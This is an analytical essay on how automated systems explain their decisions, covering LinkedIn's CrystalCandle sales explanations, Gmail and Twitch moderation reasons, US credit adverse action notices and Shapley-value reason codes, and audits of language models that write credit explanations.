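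LinkedIn's sales alerts previously followed fixed rules, such as recommending a client if views of its job adverts had risen by more than 10% over the past month. Predictive models could improve the recommendations, but salespeople could not see the reasons behind them. Yang and colleagues chose templates because a neural text generator must be trained on example explanations, and salespeople rarely write down how they reached a decision.

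### One client, step by step

In the paper's main example, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) uses over 100 features to predict whether a client will buy more job slots when its contract is up for renewal. One client scores 0.85, in the top 2%. LIME, one of several attribution methods that CrystalCandle supports, produces a list that begins with paid_job_s4 (0.030), job_view_s4 (0.013) and hire_cntr_s3 (0.011). The suffix "s4" means last month, and "s3" means the month before.

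Few salespeople could use such a list, so the data scientists who own the model fill in a file that places every feature in four layers.

| Layer | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original feature | job_view_s4 | Supplies a value and an attribution score |
| Super-feature | Views per job | Gets one sentence |
| Ultra-feature | Job view | Groups sentences that overlap, such as views per job and viewers per job |
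| Category | Product performance | Groups sentences that belong in one paragraph |

The first version had only the top two layers. Yang and colleagues added the others after users complained of repetition and asked for paragraphs.

The file also assigns a template to each super-feature. The template for views per job is "___ changed from ___ to ___ (___%) in the last month". The program inserts the name, the value of job_view_s3 (200) and the value of job_view_s4 (300), calculates the percentage, and prints "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month." The program doesn't use the attribution scores to fill the gaps. Both months' values appear because the template has a gap for each, even if only one of them affected the model's output.

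The scores decide which sentences a salesperson sees. A sentence for the group of features $g$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(g) = \max_{i \in g}\, w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution score of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the data scientists can set. In a second example, with larger scores and all weights at 1, CrystalCandle ranks three sentences and keeps the best one from each ultra-feature.

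| Sentence | Scores of its features | Sentence score | Ultra-feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views per job changed … | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.6 | Job view | Printed first |
| Purchased 30 job slots … | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.4 | Job slots | Printed second |
| Viewers per job changed … | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 | Job view | Removed as a duplicate |

Taking the largest score is simple, but it can distort the comparison between groups. The four features about views and viewers have a combined score of 1.3, against 0.7 for the two about job slots. Their best sentences score 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, which makes the groups look much closer. Attribution methods often divide the credit among features that carry similar information, so the largest score can understate the importance of a group with many overlapping features.

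As a last, optional step, the program joins sentences from the same category with words such as "and" or "moreover".

### What the sentence leaves out

The "+50%" in the finished sentence is the growth in views, not the effect of that growth on the prediction. In the main example, paid job posts also rose by 50%, from 10 to 15, so the two sentences look equally important, even though the score for paid job posts was more than twice as high. The salesperson reads in the introduction that these changes drive the prediction, but the four scores in the printed list add up to only 0.063. If they are on the same scale as the model's output of 0.85, as LIME scores usually are, most of the prediction comes from something else.

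The direction of the effect is also missing. Yang and colleagues do not specify how the ranking treats negative scores. Evidence against a purchase will rarely appear if the ranking keeps the minus signs, but it can be listed among the supposed drivers of the purchase if the ranking ignores them.

*Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023), a later LinkedIn paper, contains a mocked-up example of the problem. The example explains why a client is "very likely" to spend more. The first reason is that the client hired 240 people in the past year, and the second is that 113 employees left. A salesperson has to guess whether the departures raised the prediction, because the client has vacancies to fill, or lowered it, because the client is in trouble.

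The template also describes a change in a feature's value when the score is only for its current level. In the main example, the score of 0.013 belongs to last month's views. The model might have given the same prediction if the client had received 300 views in both months, in which case the rise was irrelevant. An analyst could check this by setting the earlier month's views to 300 and rerunning the model, but CrystalCandle does not include this step.

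Some of the system's optional settings make its sentences reflect the model less closely. The data scientists can lower the weight of a feature that predicts well but would not interest a salesperson. They can also set thresholds. In the paper's sample file, the threshold for views per job allows only increases of more than 10%, so a fall in views would never appear, even if it were the model's most important feature. A sentence can also include facts that the model never received, such as the website a customer visited most, as long as it contains at least one of the model's features. In the sample file, the price of the job slots is such an outside fact, although the ranking example gives it an attribution score of 0.4.

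To decide what to do, salespeople need to know whether changing a feature would change the outcome. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI is explaining itself to humans and its paying off* (2022), LinkedIn's staff use the explanations to direct clients to training and support. This use assumes that the prediction would rise if the feature rose, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that Shapley values cannot guarantee this. It also assumes that the client would actually buy more. Views per job might only reflect a company's growth, in which case a training course that doubled them would sell no extra job slots.

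### Clicks, revenue and satisfaction

By the end of 2020, LinkedIn was showing CrystalCandle's sentences to more than 5,000 sales representatives, who looked after more than three million accounts. To evaluate them, Yang and colleagues first compared how often salespeople clicked on the new alerts and on the old rule-based ones over the same three months. Then they ran a split test, in which each salesperson received alerts for a random share of their clients and none for the rest. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alerts had no effect.

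| Measure | CrystalCandle alerts | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, learning products | 5.9% | 2.4% (rule-based alerts) | Below 0.001 |
| Clicks, hiring products | 2.3% | 1.7% (rule-based alerts) | 0.012 |
| Upsell rate, job slots | 17.0% | 14.0% (no alerts) | 0.084 |
| Average spending, job slots | $65,733 | $32,626 (no alerts) | 0.074 |
| Upsell rate, recruiter product | 9.6% | 5.9% (no alerts) | 0.214 |
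| Average spending, recruiter product | $25,863 | $2,908 (no alerts) | 0.071 |

The difference in clicks is fairly solid statistically, but it has several possible causes. The new alerts had explanations, but they also used a better prediction method. Their novelty could have attracted clicks too, though Yang and colleagues waited a month after the launch before counting to reduce this effect. On the main sales platform, salespeople had to click through to see the full list of reasons, so a click can show interest in an alert before the salesperson has read its explanation.

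None of the four results from the split test is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The recruiter test ran during the hiring freezes of the COVID-19 pandemic, which left few sales to count. The figures for spending on job slots are also inconsistent. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.074 for a difference of $33,000, but with their standard errors of about $4,700 and $4,500, the p-value should be far below 0.001.

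Even a clear result would not have shown that the explanations helped. Salespeople saw either an alert with an explanation or no alert at all, so any gain could have come entirely from the prediction. Separating the two effects would require a third group of clients, for whom salespeople saw the prediction without an explanation.

The survey was even smaller, with ten sales representatives rating the recommendations from 1 ("not helpful at all") to 5 ("couldn't do my job without them"). The average was 3.5. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that satisfaction is the only reasonable measure of an explanation's success. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system is a good argument against that view, because its random but sensible-looking colours would also satisfy users.

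These figures all measure use, revenue or satisfaction, not faithfulness. The sentences could raise all three without being faithful, because they are true statements about the client. One salesperson liked having the information in one place without running several reports, but randomly chosen facts would be just as convenient. LinkedIn could have tested its sentences against ones built from random facts, as Hong and Roth tested their templates against randomly chosen sentences.

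### Ambiguous wording and reusable templates

Salespeople's first complaints were about the wording. One early sentence, "Distinct countries of job posts changed value", could refer to the countries where the adverts' readers lived or to those where the client was recruiting. Yang and colleagues reviewed the sentences with sales representatives in several working sessions and rewrote the descriptions. Tests of the attribution scores could not have found this fault, because it came entirely from the way the explanations were put into words.

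They also recommend writing templates that fit as many features as possible. The template for changes works for any figure recorded in two successive months, while a quantity and its price need a separate template. When LinkedIn extended the system from job slots to its recruiter product, it reused over 80% of the templates and cut the preparation time by more than half. The drawback of reuse is that many features share the same claim, so the system presents the change in every monthly figure as a reason for the prediction, whether or not the model responds to that change.

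### Later use at LinkedIn

Jena and colleagues describe a second product, Account Prioritizer, which ranks a salesperson's existing clients by how much their spending is likely to grow or shrink. In a focus group, salespeople had said that scores alone were not very helpful, and that they wanted to check the reasons against their own knowledge. LinkedIn therefore added CrystalCandle's sentences in a pop-up window.

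In a six-month test with about 4,500 clients in each group, renewal bookings relative to target were 8.08% higher for clients whose scores the salespeople could see. The test again compared scores with explanations to no scores, though Cyprus Mail reported the result as a gain from software that explains its conclusions. Jena and colleagues give no p-value or margin of error. They report that 85% of sales representatives adopted the product, meaning they looked at the scores at least once.

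In a further comparison, growth was 20.4% higher for representatives who became regular users than for those who remained occasional users. The researchers matched the two groups on factors such as region, experience and account size, but could not match them on motivation. Ambitious salespeople may both use the tool more and sell more.

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University suggested to Cyprus Mail that explanations may not be needed. People trust Tylenol and Google Maps without understanding how they work, because rigorous testing has dispelled most doubts. LinkedIn argues that nobody can judge an algorithm's integrity without understanding its reasoning. Explanations must be faithful to provide that understanding, but LinkedIn's evaluations did not test whether they were.

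By 2025, LinkedIn had a successor system that predicts how much a sales contact would add to a client's spending. In *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI*, Zhao, Jena and colleagues (2025) train one model on clients that received sales outreach and another on clients that did not, then subtract the second model's prediction from the first's. The difference estimates the effect of contacting the client, but not the effect of raising any particular feature. The system still uses templates when a feature's value passes a threshold, alongside explanations from a language model.

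In a survey covering 142 accounts, 86% of responses expressed satisfaction with the explanations. Zhao and colleagues add that the highest-ranked features were those that salespeople look for, which reinforced trust. This agreement is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but if a model relied on something unexpected, an accurate explanation would have to differ from what salespeople expect.

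### Fixed reasons for spam and moderation

Some other services also use fixed sentences to explain a text classifier's decisions, but their makers disclose much less than LinkedIn does. Google and Twitch, the two best-known examples, have not explained how their software chooses which reason to show.

Google has shown such sentences in Gmail since 2010. Takacsi-Nagy (2010), in *A Priority Inbox update*, announced that users could hover over the marker on an important message and read, for example, "Important mainly because of the people in the conversation." The model behind the marker is public. According to Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, it was a linear model with hundreds of features, including recent terms in the subject line and how often the user reads mail from the sender. It computes

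$$s = \sum_i f_i\,(g_i + w_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $g_i$ is its weight for all users and $w_i$ is an adjustment for this user. Gmail marks the message as important if $s$ exceeds the user's personal threshold.

Faithful reasons would be easy to produce for a linear model like this one. Suppose the features about people add 1.2, those about words add 0.6, and the threshold is 1. Without the features about people, the sum would be 0.6 and Gmail would not mark the message, so "mainly because of the people" would be accurate. Google may have chosen its sentences this way, but Aberdeen and colleagues do not mention them. Google's current help page, *Importance markers in Gmail*, lists some of the signals and explains that users can hover to see the reason, but it does not describe how Gmail selects that reason.

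*Learn why a message ended up in your spam folder* (Czajka, 2012) announced that Gmail would show a brief explanation at the top of every spam message. Google's *Report spam in Gmail* now explains what the warnings mean and what to do about them, but not what triggers each one. Spam Resource's *Gmail* (2025) lists nine different warning sentences from one month of spam. One says only that the message resembles earlier spam, so the sender can't tell from it which words or links to change. Others refer to the user's own actions, such as unsubscribing from a mailing list, and are much easier to check.

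Gmail put Spam Resource's newsletter in one reader's spam folder, with the explanation that he had reported it. He was sure he hadn't, and suspected the real reason was that he had stopped opening it. This is a single anecdote, and he may have clicked the wrong button, but nobody outside Google can tell whether the explanation was true without knowing how Gmail chooses it.

Twitch, a live-streaming service, comes closer to token-level attribution. According to Twitch's *EventSub subscription types*, when its AutoMod filter holds back a chat message, moderators' software receives a category such as "aggressive", a severity level and the positions of certain stretches of text. Twurple's *EventSubAutoModMessageAutoMod*, the documentation of an independent programming library, describes these stretches as the text that caused AutoMod to catch the message. That is a causal claim, and Twitch doesn't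 say whether it has tested it by deleting the text. If the message contains a term that the channel has banned, the software instead receives the term's identifier and position, which give the exact reason because the filter only had to find the term.

SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, can explain a whole decision this exactly. Each of its rules has a fixed description and a public number of points, and by default a message counts as spam once its total reaches 5. If three rules add 2.5, 2 and 1 points, the report lists all three next to the total of 5.5. A reader can work out that removing any one of them would have let the message through. The report shows the full calculation, so no attribution method is needed.

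Even so, a description can go beyond what its rule detects. One rule in SpamAssassin's documentation has the description "Claims compliance with senate bill 1618". The rule searches for a reference to a particular paragraph of that bill, so an email from a lawyer criticising the paragraph could also match and be given a false description, even though the points listed for the rule would be correct.

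The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" for moderation decisions (ITIF, *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act*, 2025). Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million such statements from eight very large platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally. This reversal rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the stated reasons, because a platform can give an accurate reason for a wrong decision.

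## Reasons for refusal in credit notices

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons, and federal rules govern how it words them. The letter, called an adverse action notice, is in effect an explanation template with legal force. Congress introduced this duty in a 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Some lenders now make these decisions with machine learning models, so they need an attribution method to identify the reasons.

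### What a notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The lender can state its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to request them. Either way, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's two examples of an inadequate answer: that the decision followed the lender's internal standards, and that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

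The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, publishes sample letters in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The first is a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "Length of employment", "Bankruptcy" and "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report", followed by a line for any other reason. A lender may not just tick the closest reason. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

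The CFPB's official comments on the regulation (*Comment for 1002.9*) require reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a scoring system makes the decision, the lender may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal one, even if it has no obvious connection to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car. LinkedIn's system would break both rules, because its sentences can include facts the model never received, and LinkedIn's data scientists can play down a feature that would not interest a salesperson.

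The comments are otherwise lenient. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The comments don't require a specific number of reasons, though they say that more than four are unlikely to help, and they give no threshold for when a reason counts as principal.

Some refusals can be explained without an attribution method. If a lender automatically rejects anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the bankruptcy is the exact reason, and the lender must state it. If an application passes the scoring system but a loan officer then turns it down, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

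A notice can also list the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four of these factors, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries. They explain only the score, which may be just one of the lender's inputs, so the comments state that listing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

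### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB has withdrawn the two circulars that applied these rules to complex models. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders owe applicants accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. Circular 2023-03 added that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist if it did not specifically and accurately identify the principal reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates both withdrawals to 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 documents in total. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reports that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. According to NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau did not question the content of any of the 67 documents.

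The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that circulars are statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties, so lenders' duties are the same without them. The statute, the regulation and the official comments still apply, and the appendix still forbids lenders from ticking the closest reason.

The 2026 amendments to Regulation B do not change the notices either. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the main rule left the notification requirements in place. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* summarises the rule, which the bureau published on 22 April with an effective date of 21 July. It removes liability for policies that are neutral on their face but have discriminatory effects, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Fair Housing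 Alliance and three other organisations are challenging the rule in court (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

A second rule, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, issued on 1 May, states that lenders no longer have to include denial reasons in the data they report about small-business loans. These data are separate from the notices that applicants receive.

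One purpose of the notices is to discourage discrimination. Congress reasoned that lenders who have to explain a refusal are less likely to base it on something like race or sex. Shanklin and colleagues point out that having to explain refusals mainly deters direct discrimination, which remains illegal under the April rule. The rule may therefore not weaken this purpose much.

### From a credit score to a list of reasons

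The official comments describe two acceptable ways of selecting reasons, and both suit a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. With these invented figures, the two methods disagree:

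| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 15 | 40 | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| Recent inquiries | 10 | 20 | 10 | 28 | 18 |

The first method gives length of employment as the leading reason, and the second gives recent inquiries. Under the comments, a creditor may use either method, or any other that produces substantially similar results.

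On a scorecard, the points for one factor do not depend on the others. In a machine learning model, a high card balance may count for more when the applicant has also missed payments, so the lender has to decide how to divide a joint effect. Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for this, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure has four steps:

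1. Sort the model's inputs into groups that an applicant would understand, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose a reference, the record of a real or hypothetical applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the groups.
4. Name the groups with the largest values as the principal reasons.

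The score is the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the probability that the applicant will default divided by the probability that she won't. Let $s$ be this score, $x$ the applicant's record and $b$ the reference. For any set of groups $S$, the program builds a mixed record with the applicant's values in those groups and the reference's values everywhere else, and calculates

$$v(S) = s(x_S, b_{-S}) - s(b).$$

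Suppose a model has three groups and refuses anyone whose log-odds of default exceed −2.0, a probability of about 12%. The reference has log-odds of −3.0 (5%) and the applicant has log-odds of −0.9 (29%). The scores in this table are invented.

| Groups with the applicant's values | Log-odds of default | Rise above the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 0 |
| Late payments | −2.2 | 0.8 |
| Card use | −2.6 | 0.4 |
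| Recent applications | −2.7 | 0.3 |
| Late payments and card use | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| Late payments and recent applications | −1.9 | 1.1 |
| Card use and recent applications | −2.3 | 0.7 |
| All three | −0.9 | 2.1 |

Late payments alone add 0.8 and card use alone adds 0.4, but together they add 1.8, so 0.6 is a joint effect. The program can switch the three groups from the reference's values to the applicant's in six orders. Late payments add 0.8 in the three orders where they come before card use and 1.4 in the other three, so their Shapley value, the average over all six orders, is 1.1. Card use adds 0.4 in the three orders where it comes before late payments and 1.0 in the other three, so its Shapley value is 0.7. Recent applications always add 0.3. The three values sum to 2.1, the whole difference between the applicant and the reference.

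A notice with two reasons would therefore name late payments and card use without giving their sizes or mentioning the reference. The checklist doesn't indicate that there was a comparison, but one of the CFPB's sample letters does, introducing its list with "The reasons you did not score well compared with other applicants were".

### The choice of reference applicant

A different reference can produce different reasons. If the reference in the example had the same late payments as the applicant, switching that group would change nothing, and late payments would score zero.

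In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how often this matters. They simulated credit records with six groups of characteristics and trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, to predict default. The model refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 whose risk was just low enough for approval. In one version they picked the 50 at random from this narrow band, and in the other they picked those most similar to the refused applicant, judged by how often the trees sorted both records into the same final branch. They repeated the experiment on five simulated datasets.

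Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the comparison group and replaced the model with the exact formula behind the simulated defaults, the leading reason changed for only about 7%. Models from two other software libraries produced the same leading reason as the original model for 94% to 97% of applicants. A more accurate model could therefore affect a lender's notices less than a different comparison group would.

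The table shows one applicant whose leading reason changed. Revolving credit means credit cards and similar accounts. The figures for the references are averages, and dollar amounts are rounded to the nearest hundred.

| | Applicant | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revolving limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Total limit on these accounts | $30,800 | $15,900 | $29,500 |
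| Amount owed on them | $16,200 | $8,200 | $8,100 |
| Accounts 30 or more days late | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Accounts 90 or more days late | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Age of oldest account, in months | 294 | 81 | 181 |
| **Contribution of late payments** | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| **Contribution of revolving credit** | | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| **Contribution of age of accounts** | | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| **Total difference in log-odds** | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

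The random references used as much of their limits as the applicant did, so revolving credit could not explain why they passed and she failed. Few had a seriously late account, so late payments became the main reason. The similar references had all paid late at some point but used much less of their credit, so revolving credit became the main reason. In the first comparison, late payments can contribute more than the total of 1.76 because other groups counted in the applicant's favour.

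All the applicants were simulated, and Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was especially large. Still, both lists add up to the full difference between the applicant and her references, so completeness is no reason to prefer either list. A lender that didn't want to mention a factor could look for references that share it with the applicant. An auditor could detect this only by knowing how the lender chose its references.

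These contributions also differ from how much a characteristic adds to a prediction of default. Across the refused applicants, revolving credit contributed an average of 0.42 to the score difference. But once the rest of the record was known, it raised the true log-odds of default by only 0.19, because late payments and inquiries already reflected much of the same financial stress. The contribution to the score is the relevant figure for a notice, since the comments require notices to give the factors the system actually scored, even if their connection to creditworthiness is unclear.

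### From a group to a reason

A large contribution from the revolving credit group doesn't show whether the lender should write "high balance", "low limit" or "high share of limit in use". Sudjianto and Burakov grouped the three fields because the share is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one would create a record that no applicant could have. Adding up the Shapley values for the separate fields usually gives a different total from the group's contribution.

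In the case above, the applicant's limit was close to the similar references' limits, but her balance was twice as high. Sudjianto and Burakov think this points to the share of her limit in use, but the group score alone cannot confirm it. The lender would have to run the model again with a lower balance, then with a higher limit, recalculating the share each time. Halving the balance and doubling the limit both reduce the share from 53% to about 26%, so if the model responds equally to both, the share is the better description. The extra runs matter because the appendix tells lenders to treat factors separately if they consider them separately.

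A notice can name the right field and still mislead the applicant. With the random references, the only groups that counted against this applicant were late payments and the age of her accounts. A notice listing both could include "length of credit history", which the rules allow because the lender need not explain the direction of the effect. Her oldest account was more than 24 years old, and its age counted against her, but almost anyone reading the notice would think her history was too short. If the lender ticked "Limited credit experience" on the sample checklist, the stated reason would be false.

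Sudjianto and Burakov built this reversal into their simulation, in which a short credit history lowers the risk for people who use much of their available credit. The simulation is not evidence that real lenders' models behave this way, but machine learning models can learn such reversals, and a notice that names only the factor would not show them.

### The choices that the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues examined whether the wording and purposes of the law justify the choices in the Wells Fargo procedure. They considered only refusals that a model and its threshold make without human involvement.

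There is good support for using a reference close to the cutoff. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and the first method in the comments uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The notices are also meant to educate applicants by showing where they fell short. In the three-group example, the reference was 1.0 below the cutoff. The applicant needed to lower her log-odds by only 1.1, but the contributions account for a difference of 2.1, so almost half of that difference was unnecessary for approval.

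The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the pass mark, and Nair and colleagues discuss using the closest point at which the model would change its decision. Their illustration, however, uses a hypothetical applicant at a favourable 75th percentile on every input. That person would probably pass easily, so the reasons would describe how the refused applicant differs from a strong candidate.

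The law also permits a reference with no connection to the pass mark, though, because the comments' second method compares the applicant with everyone. Nor does choosing a reference near the cutoff settle which reason comes first. In Sudjianto and Burakov's experiment, two sets of references from the same narrow band near the cutoff gave different leading reasons for about a third of refused applicants. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference that lies in the direction of the refused applicant, which suggests a similar record, but the lender still has to decide how to measure similarity.

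They found no such support for the way Shapley values divide joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds by 4 only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
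| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the credit bureau had misreported her card use, the notice would give her no reason to check it, even though one purpose of these notices is to get errors corrected.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately would solve this problem but create another. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, both score zero because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, as with Dave's job and city in the Captum example. Shanklin and colleagues therefore conclude that the law's purposes count against the Shapley ranking in some cases, but they don't provide a replacement.

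The argument for Shapley values is that they avoid counting a joint effect twice. That is useful if the "principal reasons" are the factors responsible for the largest shares of the score difference, but the comments don't require this reading. The methods in the comments compare each factor's points with an average, which is straightforward on a scorecard because there are no joint effects to divide. These methods offer little guidance for a model with joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues also left for future work how to assess the model's response to each change and how to combine the results.

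### Accurate reasons and useful ones

An accurate reason can still be no help to the applicant. She cannot undo a bankruptcy, and she can only wait for her length of residence to increase. The law still requires the lender to name such factors if they were principal reasons for the refusal. Replacing them with something she could change would make the notice more encouraging but less faithful.

The two-reason notice in the three-group example shows how an accurate explanation can misdirect someone. These are the model's decisions if the applicant's values change to those of the reference:

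| Groups changed to the reference's values | Log-odds of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | −2.3 | Approve |
| Card use | −1.9 | Refuse |
| Recent applications | −1.2 | Refuse |
| Card use and recent applications | −2.2 | Approve |

The applicant can't erase her late payments, so she pays down her cards and applies again, but is refused again. She would have been approved if she had also waited until her recent applications no longer counted, but the notice omitted that group of features because it had the smallest Shapley value. Listing all three groups would have helped and stayed within the suggested limit of four reasons, but it would not have told her which changes were enough for approval.

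Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem describes this problem, and the lender can avoid it by running the model on the altered records, as in the table. But this test shows only what the current model would do. The lender may have changed its model or threshold by the time the applicant applies again, and paying down a card may affect other parts of her record.

US law doesn't require lenders to give this kind of advice. A lender that did would need to state what it had changed and what it had held constant, because "lower your card use" would be misleading without "and wait before applying for more credit".

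### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado's legislature passed a broader duty to explain in 2024, in Senate Bill 24-205. As passed, the bill covered adverse decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment when an AI system was a substantial factor. Like the federal rule, it required the principal reasons for the decision. It also required the type and source of the data and a statement of how, and to what degree, the AI system had contributed. The person affected would have a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. Legislators have since revised the law, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

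In the European Union, the duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), after a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

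If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

The court also suggested that a company might give a sufficient explanation by telling the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Unlike a list of principal reasons, this describes causal influence. For the applicant in the three-group example, the lender could write: "If your card use had matched the reference applicant's and nothing else had changed, we would still have refused you. If your recent applications had matched too, we would have approved you." The lender can check both sentences by running the model twice, and neither depends on how Shapley values divide a joint effect.

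## Language models that write the reasons

Instead of filling in a template, a lender can give the attribution scores to a language model and ask it to write the reasons as a paragraph, which anyone can check against the scores. A lender can also let a language model make the decision and then ask it why. In that case there is no table of scores to check against, so finding out whether the explanation is true requires experiments on the model.

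### An audited credit explanation

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system that gives scores to a language model, then checked what the model wrote. Four tree-based models and a neural network jointly predict whether a borrower will default. The system averages LIME scores with scores from SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values. It passes the result to phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model from 2023 that is small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

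To keep phi-2 close to the evidence, the prompt gives scores for only the four features with the largest scores for this applicant, and whether each one increases or decreases the risk. It also contains the predicted probability, the applicant's details and a list of the features that matter most across all applicants. phi-2 always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt produces the same text. Pratama and Tseng describe further rules, such as avoiding jargon and numbers, but the prompt they print doesn't include them. The printed prompt has phi-2 act as a credit risk officer, compare the case with typical patterns and make a recommendation. These instructions make phi-2 more likely to draw on what it learned about lending in training.

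In the audited case, a 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 a year wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The predicted probability of default was 94%. phi-2 wrote that the risk was high "due to their age, income, and home ownership status", and that the venture increased it further.

| Factor | Score | Effect on risk according to the score | Effect according to phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
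| Loan amount | 0.330 | Raises it | Not mentioned |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Income | −0.057 | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Age | −0.009 | Lowers it | Raises it |

Only the statement about home ownership had the right direction. phi-2 also left out the loan amount, which had a score almost three times the next largest and would strike most people as the obvious reason. Age was not among the four scored features in the prompt, so phi-2 must have taken it from the applicant's details.

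Pratama and Tseng think phi-2's expectations about credit overrode the scores. That could explain the venture, since people often regard new businesses as risky. It doesn't explain the income, because most people would expect $92,000 a year to count in the applicant's favour. Perhaps phi-2 treated every fact it mentioned as a reason for the high risk.

The scores were also unreliable. Across all applicants, the SHAP and LIME lists of the ten most important features had eight in common, but the correlation between their rankings of those eight was only 0.43. LIME's top feature was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Changing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted probability by 7.8 percentage points on average.

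Pratama and Tseng add that the score for income had its more common sign for only 53% of applicants, which they compare to a coin flip. This is weaker evidence of instability. A score compares the applicant with typical borrowers, so even a stable model should count income in favour of people who earn more than most and against people who earn less. Unstable scores also don't explain phi-2's errors, because the prompt stated the directions for income and the venture.

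This case shows that a restricted prompt does not guarantee accuracy. Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that they cannot tell from one case how often such errors happen.

### Error rates of five writers

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured error rates for five more capable models. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets and linked the predictions to decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Each model received the three features with the largest SHAP scores, including their directions, and explained the decision in up to 250 words. A sixth model then listed the claims in each text so that they could be compared with the scores. The researchers checked its lists for 100 texts by hand and found 94 fully correct.

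| Writer | Values correct | Directions correct | Order of importance correct | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | $7.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | $4.00 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | $0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | $0.30 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | $0.10 |

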